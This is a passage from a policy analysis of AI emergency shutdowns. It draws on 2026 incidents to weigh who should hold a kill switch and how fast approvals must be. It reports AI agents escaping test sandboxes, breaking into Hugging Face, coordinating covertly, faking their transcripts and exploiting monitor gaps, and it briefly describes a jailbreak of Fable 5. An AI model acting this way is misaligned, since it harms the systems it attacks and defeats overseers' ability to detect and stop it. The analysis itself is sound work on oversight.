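In a letter to Anthropic, Representative Greg Casar (2026) noted that an OpenAI team had seen models communicating without permission in late May. Nobody escalated the finding, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack about eight weeks later. Anthropic started its own review only on 23 July, two days after that disclosure, and found a break-in that had gone unnoticed since April. It searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident, dating from January, which it discovered in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found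 nothing else as severe.

An official who depended on the companies' reports would have learned of these incidents even later, so the delays are a poor argument for moving the switch to a government office unless that office has its own access to the logs. The delays do weaken the claim that the operator sees the alarm first, since another company's announcement effectively alerted Anthropic.

The pauses are also weak evidence of whether a company would switch off a product that customers are paying for. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August announcement covered only some training, and according to tbreak, OpenAI kept serving models to customers. OpenAI did delay Astra's release, which presumably cost it future revenue, but postponing a product is easier than withdrawing one that hospitals and banks already use.

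Both companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher quoted by tbreak, had called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release". That seems too harsh given how much work OpenAI stopped, but outsiders had little means of checking most of it.

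### Unwilling, unable, compromised or undecided

The Brown University paper describes four kinds of failure, in which a developer is unwilling, unable, compromised or undecided, and the events of 2026 offer some evidence on each.

Colgan and colleagues trace unwillingness to commercial and legal concerns. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays", and estimates that monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors. A company can bear such costs and still hesitate to stop, because most of the harm from carrying on may fall on other people. Suppose a halt loses the company L in revenue whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents harm C if it is real. If p is the probability that the alarm is real and s is the share of the harm that comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, then halting pays for the company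 only when

p × s × C > L, or p > L / (s × C).

Suppose a halt would cost a company $10 million and, if the alarm is real, prevent $1 billion of harm. A company that expected to bear all the harm would halt if the probability of a real alarm was above 1%. If it expected to bear only 2% of the harm, it would halt only if that probability was above 50%. If it expected to bear 1% or less, it would never gain by halting. Heavier liability would raise the share a company expects to bear, so a government could make companies readier to halt without holding a switch itself.

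Competition also makes it harder for a company to stop on its own. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its control of them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's explanation was based on what would happen if one developer paused alone. Anthropic still paused some work that summer. By the end of August it was also calling for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, which suggests it doesn't think voluntary pauses by single companies are enough.

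A willing developer may still be unable to act. In the paper's example of the hacking firm, even a perfect switch at the developer would have stopped the wrong copies. The firm had its own switch but saw no reason to use it because it had been deceived by false logs.

A compromised company may believe that it still has control. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI system could take over the computers that would carry out a shutdown order. The weakness that METR and Redwood found might at least have let an agent hide from the monitors, although OpenAI's own tests found no easy way for agents to reach the internet unseen. Opponents of government switches sometimes describe the same danger. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out its human controllers, a scenario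 the article attributes to science fiction. In that scenario, the company's own switch would be among the first things to fail.

People inside a single company can disagree, as they did over the May warning that OpenAI did not escalate. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a sensible response because uncertainty now leads to a pause, but it works only if the monitoring raises an alarm and staff follow the rule even when stopping is expensive.

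Misuse by the company itself is a separate problem. Colgan and colleagues exclude misuse by a human operator from their definition of lost control because, they argue, somebody can order the system's owner to act. If only the companies control the switch, nobody can give that order quickly. A hacking firm pleased with its agent's work would keep the agent running until a court intervened.

### Compute outside anyone's reach

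Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in November 2026 that no single kill switch can solve the problem, according to NDTV. She said this is because some AI systems run on computing power outside American jurisdiction or that "you don't control", and others may run with no human in charge. She favours emergency shutdowns at several layers and expects them to help "maybe to some extent, but not completely".

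This limits governments as much as companies. OpenAI can stop its own agents but not a copy on a stranger's server, and an American official cannot give orders to a data centre in a country that refuses to cooperate. A switch built into the chips could reach some of those machines, unless the owner had removed it. It would not work on older chips made without one, or on chips from makers that refused to include it.

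## How much time there is to decide

Requiring several approvals is too slow only if the wait changes the outcome. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 can help test this, because the companies and some of those affected have published dates and, in one case, times to the minute. The incidents all began in tests or training, and where people intervened, they stopped software or cut network access and did not disable any chips. However, the steps leading up to the decision to act would be much the same in a shutdown of AI compute.

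### Four incidents from 2026

The attack on Hugging Face has two rows in the table below because Hugging Face and OpenAI each had to notice it and respond. Times in those rows are in UTC, and the Medicare dates are Australian.

| Incident | Onset | Detection | Attribution | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face: Hugging Face's response | 11 July, 04:38 (first data taken from its servers) | About 11 July | 20 July | 13 July, 14:14 (last recorded action) |
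| Attack on Hugging Face: OpenAI's response | 8 July, 00:06 (agents reach the internet) | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July | From 19 July, 17:37 |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, 4–5 am | By 12 August | By 12 August | No halt reported; the agency began checking the flaw on 14 September |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | April | 23 July | 24 July | 23 July |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | No time published | No time published | Apparently 20 September |

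The times for OpenAI come from the technical report it published in August. Its agents reached the public internet from a test environment that should have prevented this, and eleven and a half days passed before an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's own network. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for nearly six days. Responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. They linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and found and shut down the last version of the model family on 29 July.

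Hugging Face ended the attack without knowing whose agents it was fighting. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it did so two days after detecting the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that several security systems had produced warnings, but nobody connected them or raised their priority during the attack. An outside official with a switch for OpenAI's chips would have had no reason to use it before 20 July, because nobody knew the agents were running on them.

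The Medicare case was even slower. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes how an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of old runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's own email.

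Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Press accounts of OpenAI's September incident, which led to its 11-day pause, give dates but no times.

If each halt had needed an approval that took an hour, the delays would have grown by these amounts:

| Interval | Length | Increase from a one-hour approval |
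|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internet access to first stop | 281.5 hours | 0.4% |
| OpenAI: alert to first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | 18% |
| Hugging Face: first data taken to last action | 57.6 hours | 1.7% |
| Medicare: breach to OpenAI's record of it | At most 54 days | About 0.08% |
| Anthropic: earliest April incident to stop | 12 to 16 weeks | 0.05% or less |
| OpenAI: September incident to stop | Apparently under a day | At least 4% |

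Detection was clearly the bottleneck at OpenAI in July, in the Medicare case and at Anthropic. It took up 98% of the time between the July agents' first internet access and OpenAI's first stop. Hugging Face seems to have noticed the attack quickly, then needed two days to understand and end it. The September accounts don't give enough detail to tell. No one reports that a halt had to wait for authorization in any of these cases.

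OpenAI also had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity from the same kind of test, but the on-call staff investigated and advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July they took the affected software offline and rebuilt it, but tests resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Nobody requested a halt, so requiring more signatures would not have delayed one. Letting any one of several reviewers stop the test might have helped, because only one would have had to take the June alert seriously.

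An hour is also optimistic for an approval that nobody has prepared for. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat for about 35 and a half hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. If OpenAI's halt on 19 July had needed consent through channels like these, the approval would have taken almost 40 times as long as everything else after the alert.

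### What can happen in an hour

The percentages above wrongly treat every hour of an incident as equally harmful. According to noze, Hugging Face reconstructed 1,135 actions from 10 July, when the agents were mostly looking around, and 7,677 from 11 July, when they broke in and spread. An hour's delay would have allowed about 47 more actions on the first day and 320 on the second.

The first minutes of the break-in left less time to decide than these averages suggest. The agents began attacking Hugging Face's servers at 04:35 on 11 July. Three minutes later they had taken data from the servers, and 26 minutes after that they had posted working credentials on a message board they shared with other agents. If someone had seen the data leave and immediately asked for permission to stop the agents, an hour's wait would have been too long to keep the credentials from spreading, but a wait of 16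 minutes, the average for the 3-of-5 quorum in the earlier example, might have been short enough.

A large group of agents can also do things that a single agent can't. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Within a few hours of the first post, the main message board had more than 50 agents and a thousand messages. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Stopping one run would have left hundreds of others working, so approvers would have had to decide how many runs to halt as well as whether a halt was needed.

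The events of 19 July are the best evidence that approval time can matter even after a slow start. All of them took place inside OpenAI's own systems:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises an alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server | 3 h 56 min |
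| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5 h 34 min |

If responders had recognised the danger at once and then waited an hour for approval, the halt would still have come before any of the later events. If they had needed two and a half hours to judge the alert, the extra hour would have determined whether the agents got the 956 secrets. The responders took longer than that even without an approval rule, so quicker judgement would have helped most that day. But once a company judges alerts faster, approvals may become its main source of delay.

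One of Anthropic's incidents left even less time to decide. A model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's security software automatically removed it after about an hour. A one-hour approval process would have taken up all of that time.

### When the system moves first

Agents may set themselves up elsewhere before an order arrives. This caveat from Colgan and colleagues applies to any halt, not only to power cuts. They warn that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device.

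The caveat can be written as a race. Let M be the time the system needs to re-establish itself, A the time that approvals take, and B the time for everything else, from detection to execution. The halt works only if

M > B + A.

Approvals cause a failure only when M lies between B and B + A. If M is shorter than B, the system would have escaped even without them, and if M is longer than B + A, there is enough time for them. In July B was more than 11 days, so an hour of approvals would hardly ever have changed the outcome.

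OpenAI now aims to complete detection and judgement within about an hour. In the next table, B is exactly one hour, the clock starts when the dangerous behaviour begins, and the time to move is assumed to follow the same exponential distribution as the approvers' response times in the earlier example. The figures are invented, and the approval time is fixed for simplicity.

| Average time the system needs to move | Halt works with no approval | With a 16-minute approval | With a one-hour approval |
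|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2% | 0.05% | Practically never |
| 1 hour | 37% | 28% | 14% |
| 1 day | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| 1 week | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.8% |

Requiring approvals is most likely to make a shutdown too late when the AI system moves about as fast as people can respond. If the system needs only ten minutes, even a single official acting alone is almost always too late.

None of the four incidents clearly tested this race. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out of the test. OpenAI's list of key events includes tools and stolen data on outside machines but no copy of the model. A milder incident occurred at OpenAI on 19 July, when a different model in a separate run found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents had not removed the keys, and a halt that covered only one model would also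 have left them for other models to use.

### Seconds, hours or days

The time available to decide is best measured from when somebody judges an alarm to be real until a halt can no longer prevent the harm. If that is only seconds, even one person can't approve a shutdown in time. Only an automatic cut-off can act that quickly, and people have to agree beforehand on what triggers it.

When there are between a few minutes and several hours to decide, the approval rule matters most. An official who can act alone may approve a halt in time when a quorum could not, but if that official is asleep, a quorum with duty officers and spare members may be faster. Whether the halt comes in time can also depend on how well the people who must approve it have prepared.

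When there are days to decide, requiring several approvals does little harm. If a training run will take another six weeks, or attackers have not begun to exploit a weakness in a model, approvers have time to examine the evidence separately and ask questions. Skipping the approvals would save an hour or two and remove most of the protection against a mistaken or malicious order.

The same incident can fall into any of these ranges, depending on when somebody notices it. If OpenAI had recognised the problem when its agents reached the internet on 8 July, it would have had more than 76 hours before they first took data from Hugging Face. At 04:38 on 11 July, 26 minutes remained before the credentials spread. By 19 July the attack was over, and no approval rule could have affected it. Better monitoring therefore gives approvers more time, but it also makes the time they take a larger share of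 the remaining delay.

This change may already have begun. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet activity, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company said this let it warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. A one-hour approval is 2% of 48 hours and 0.08% of the delay in the Medicare case. If OpenAI meets its one-hour target, the same approval would double the response time.

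An executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot, however, argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents. He says organisations should find out which credentials and networks an agent can reach and be able to revoke them one at a time. He is right that a switch does not detect anything. But he assumes it would shut down all of a company's AI systems, and an order could be as narrow as the revocations he prefers. Somebody would still have to decide who may give that order, and how fast.

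### Automatic cut-offs and the stock market

US stock exchanges have long used automatic halts for emergencies that move too fast for a committee. They introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. The present version compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its closing value on the previous day:

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 pm |
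| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same time limit |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Trading halts without anyone's approval when the index crosses a threshold. Regulators and exchanges debated the percentages and the length of the halt in advance. Each of the first two levels can trigger only once a day, which limits how often trading stops. After a halt at either level, trading resumes in 15 minutes, and nobody has to prove that the danger has passed.

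As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, the 7% breaker triggered four times, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Three of these halts came within about six minutes of the market opening. The index closed those four days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, so on three of them it finished lower than when trading had stopped. The 13% breaker never triggered.

A working group of exchanges and other market firms reviewed the episode and reported in 2021 that the mechanism had worked as intended. It found that the halts appeared to have calmed volatility without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute pause. These findings are encouraging, but the group included the people who run the system, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without the halts.

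*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which traders know that a halt is coming. Some sell early to avoid being locked in, which makes prices more volatile near the threshold and the halt more likely. An AI system, or a person misusing one, might similarly hurry to finish an attack or copy its work elsewhere as it neared a known limit.

The trigger is the hardest part to carry over to AI. A stock index is one public number, and everyone can see whether it has fallen 7%. There is no comparable number for how dangerous an AI system has become. Some narrower events are almost as clear, such as a connection to the public internet from a test that should have none. A cut-off set to respond to that connection could have stopped OpenAI's agents three days before they broke into Hugging Face, though it would have had to allow for other jobs in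 the same research environment that had permission to browse.

The trigger also has to rely on a record that the agents can't alter. METR found that agents in the July tests extensively researched how to edit or fake their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked passages, all minor. Agents that study how a test will score them could also study how a cut-off works. A measurement from network equipment outside their control would be harder for them to falsify than one based on their own logs.

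A short automatic halt can work alongside approvals by giving approvers time to answer. In the earlier example, five approvers each need 20 minutes on average to answer. At least three of them answer within 15 minutes in 55% of cases, and within an hour in 99.9%. A one-hour automatic halt would therefore almost always last long enough for a 3-of-5 quorum to extend it or let it end, and nobody would have to act alone. The throttling controls that Ma and Forzani simulated take effect in a small fraction of a second, so the chips would add little delay.

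An automatic cut-off works only for dangers that somebody foresaw well enough to define a trigger. Misuse by a paying customer may look like ordinary work until the damage appears. An adversary could also set off the cut-off repeatedly until the operator raised the threshold or switched it off. The stock market's once-a-day rule limits such disruption, but a similar rule for AI would have the same weakness as a cap on the emergency holder's orders, because an adversary could use up the allowance before a real emergency.

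### How often the middle case arises

The argument over approvals depends largely on how many emergencies leave minutes or hours to act, rather than seconds or days. Four incidents are too few to settle that. Even if half of all emergencies fell into the middle range, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that none of four chosen at random did. These four also weren't chosen at random. Two were found by searching old records, which turns up incidents that nobody caught at the time, while an agent that a duty officer stops within ten minutes may never appear in the news.

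A useful record would give five times for each incident: when the dangerous behaviour began, when the first alarm came, when someone judged the alarm to be real, when the halt took effect, and when the first irreversible harm occurred or would probably have occurred. The time between that judgement and the harm shows which range the case belongs to. Existing registers are much less precise. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, places the break-ins between April and July.

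The data needed probably exist. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and that it is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the review covers tests back to November 2025. A hundred independent incidents with good timestamps would be enough to estimate the share of middle cases to within about ten percentage points, though many of OpenAI's notices may concern the same few runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI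 says it would welcome, and the rules could require reports to include the five times.

Logs of real incidents would have to include near misses and false alarms, or they would show only the failures. They also can't show how long a quorum takes to approve a shutdown, because no company or government has used one for this purpose. Unannounced drills could measure this, particularly at weekends. The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It is also unknown how long a capable model needs to set itself up on unfamiliar machines. Evaluators could time this in a sealed environment with each new model. If the time fell from days to minutes, an approval rule that had worked well would need an automatic halt before the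 approval step.

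## What a wrongful halt costs

Letting one person act before others approve will lead to some wrongful halts. Supporters reply that these do little harm, because somebody can switch the system back on. The closest real case is the US government's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The order restricted access to models and did not disable any chips. People still disagree about whether it was justified, but users lost service either way, so it gives some idea of the harm a mistaken halt would do.

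### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

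On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not describe the threat, according to a source at the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

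The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, by which the department tells one company that particular exports need a licence. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists the two legal grounds the letter gave:

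- section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security
- section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely was not an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein nevertheless thought the legal basis plausible on its face. He explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export law most clearly covers a model's weights, which ordinary users never receive. To justify banning all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards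 were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

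David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs a council that advises the president, gave the government's account the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. He said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Newswav's *US Govt’s export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* reports that he found it hard to understand how the company could dismiss a jailbreak of what it had itself called a cyberweapon. An American official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*,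 2026).

Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

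Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's research paper, largely agrees. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. She argues that no one could remove this ability without making the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic has since trained a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. This suggests that the government was right that Anthropic could close the gap, but that doing so makes the model less useful to defenders, as Moussouris argued.

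Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because neither Amazon's paper nor the results of the government's tests appear to be public. Some evidence also supports the order. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that a few days before the order, an official at Britain's AI Security Institute had described "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5. Such a jailbreak would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic says nobody had found one by 30 June. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

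### What users lost

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the financial loss. The loss of access is well documented, but most statements about the resulting harm come from people with something at stake.

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its Canadian developers could no longer use the models. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could not regain lost competitive ground afterwards. Legion also described Fable 5 as integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). That claim is hard to accept without figures, since the public had been able to use Fable 5 for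 only three days and Anthropic's older models were still available. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The suit therefore did not settle how much Legion had lost or whether the order was lawful.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders also objected, signing an open letter that asked the government to reverse the order. Their argument is plausible because attackers can use foreign models while defenders wait for permission. Defenders might have missed vulnerabilities that the models could have helped them find. Scientific American reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had helped it find 271 vulnerabilities that it later fixed. But nobody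 has counted the flaws that went unfixed during those 18 days, or identified an attack that the models would have prevented.

The order also interrupted an evaluation of the models by Britain's AI Security Institute that might have shown whether the order was needed. Rozenshtein warned that excluding Anthropic's foreign staff might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A halt can therefore make it harder to judge whether it was needed or to fix the problem, unless the order exempts the people testing or repairing the system.

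The longest-lasting loss may be trust. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warning that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told American national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable AI they depended on. Allied governments now had reason to want the same protection against Washington. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, predicted that they would remember the lesson. But no one has shown how many foreign customers left, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed.

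Reversing the halt restored users' access within about a day but could not recover their lost working time. Afterward, a filter rejected more harmless requests, even from customers who had not noticed the halt. Any damage to trust came from showing that Washington could cut off a model overnight, so a two-day halt might have done nearly as much damage as an 18-day one.

### When the target is a shared data centre

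Halting compute could be considerably more disruptive than the June order was. That order named two models, and Anthropic could withdraw them while its other services ran normally. An order to stop a data centre stops everything running there. If a suspect agent uses one chip in 50, the order also halts the other 49, which are doing unrelated work. Some of that work may belong to customers with no connection to the company under suspicion.

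Hospitals and utilities may also depend on the site without knowing it. A hospital might buy scheduling software from a supplier that uses an AI model from a second company, which rents chips from a third. The official who signs the order would see only the data centre's name. If the hospital has never traced these links, it cannot warn the official or arrange a backup.

A company that loses one model can usually switch to another, but if a large site stops, all its customers will look for spare chips at once and may overload the remaining providers. A company's backup model could be running in the same building and stop too. In June, customers could fall back on older Anthropic models because the chips behind those models were still running.

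Restarting is also more complicated after an abrupt halt of the chips. A company can restore a withdrawn model by letting users back in, but operators of halted chips would have to bring thousands of machines back into service and check that they worked together. Training runs would lose any progress made since their last saved copy. Some customers would stay offline after the order ended, so the length of the order would understate the length of the interruption.

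These losses fall mostly on people other than the company and the government, the only parties present in June. An official who counts only the target's lost revenue will set too low a threshold for acting. A better estimate would include losses to everyone who depends on the chips, though nobody seems to keep a list of those people.

### Partial halts and substitutes

The most direct way to reduce these costs is to halt less computing. An order could suspend one customer's account, one kind of task or one model before halting a whole site. Throttling may also help, because the controls that Ma and Forzani simulated slowed a language model far more than most ordinary programs.

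A partial halt works only if the operator can separate what must stop from what may continue. Anthropic could not do this under the June order because it could not tell which users were foreign. Peter Swire, a former adviser to two presidents, told Scientific American that the complete withdrawal may have been exactly what the administration wanted. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality, presumably to comply with the order. A similar order might now affect fewer people, but users would have less privacy. Operators of shared data centres would need similar preparation, such as an up-to-date record of which customer is using which chips.

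The other remedy is a substitute that takes over when a system stops. Anthropic already has one on a small scale: when its new filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Suppose a wrongful halt costs w an hour without a substitute, and that the substitute takes S hours to start and then does a share q of the work. For a halt of T hours, where T is at least S,

cost = w × S + w × (1 − q) × (T − S).

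The table uses the earlier invented figures for acting before approval. A halt costs $10 million an hour, and waiting two hours for approval costs $100 million if the alarm is true. A further assumption is that the substitute starts after one hour and does 90% of the work. The last two columns show the probability of a true alarm above which acting first has the lower expected cost.

| Length of wrongful halt | Cost without substitute | Cost with substitute | Threshold without | Threshold with |
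|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $20 million | $11 million | 17% | 10% |
| 6 hours | $60 million | $15 million | 37.5% | 13% |
| 24 hours | $240 million | $33 million | 71% | 25% |
| 18 days | $4.3 billion | $441 million | 98% | 82% |

A good substitute avoids about 90% of the cost of an 18-day halt but only 45% of the cost of a two-hour one, because it takes an hour to start. For hospitals, how quickly a substitute starts may matter more than how much of the work it can do.

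The substitute also has to be safe from whatever prompted the halt. Moving users to older models was a sensible fallback if only Mythos-level models posed the threat, as the government says. But if the older models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, the move kept the service going and left the alleged danger in place. When chips are halted, an attacker who has taken over one data centre's management system may also control the backup site if the same company runs both.

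HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their contracts and contingency plans for sudden loss of access. This is sound advice, but small clinics and utilities may not be able to afford a second supplier, and a plan that nobody has practised may fail when it is needed.

### The June order under other rules

The actual decision came close to the single-office model, because the officials involved all served the same president. Lutnick signed the order, although Axios reports that President Trump directed Lutnick's call to Amodei. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Politico's account of calls that also involved the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director.

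A law giving one office a proper halt power might have required Lutnick to state his reasons and choose the mildest measure that would work. But it might also have given him no power in this case, because a jailbreak found by researchers does not obviously fit any of the incidents that would trigger the AI Kill Switch Act. Nobody can say whether a clearer legal duty would have changed how he read the evidence. If Anthropic had held the only switch, Fable 5 would presumably have stayed online, since officials had spent hours failing to persuade the company to withdraw it.

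About a day passed between Amazon's call and the withdrawal, so a one-hour approval by a quorum would have added only roughly 4% to that time. Its effect would have depended on who the approvers were. If they had been the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and Lutnick, they would probably all have signed, because they had heard the same evidence and were already on the calls. An approver outside the administration could have asked to see Amazon's paper and had someone try the same prompts on older models. Anthropic was already making that comparison on the day of the order, so the test evidently did not take weeks.

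An independent quorum might still have approved the halt. The British institute would be an obvious candidate for a seat, and its team thought they were close to finding a more serious jailbreak. The approvers might also have found the government's tests convincing. Refusing the halt would have spared users 18 days without the models, but if the alarm was justified, it would also have left a dangerous flaw that anyone who found it could exploit.

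A short halt with automatic expiry would probably have made the most difference. If the order had expired six hours after the letter, it would have ended at 11:21 pm, about 80 minutes after users lost access, because the withdrawal took more than four and a half hours. Even if the company had needed until the next day to restart, the interruption would have lasted a small fraction of the time it did.

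To keep the models offline until 30 June, the government would have needed six consecutive three-day confirmations. The evidence would have changed between votes. SC Media reports that the security leaders published their letter on the Sunday after the order, and Anthropic's fuller tests came during the following two weeks. At each vote, approvers could have asked why the narrower release of 26 June was not possible sooner.

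Expiry could also have done harm here, because the models might have returned before Anthropic had built its new filter. The pressure of the order may be why Anthropic built it so quickly. No one can know whether attackers would have used the technique in the meantime, or whether Anthropic would have fixed the flaw anyway. Rasser would have tried to avoid this choice with milder remedies, such as a patch and closer monitoring. Under any of these rules, foreign customers would still have learned on the first night that Washington could cut them off.

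### Standards and political favouritism

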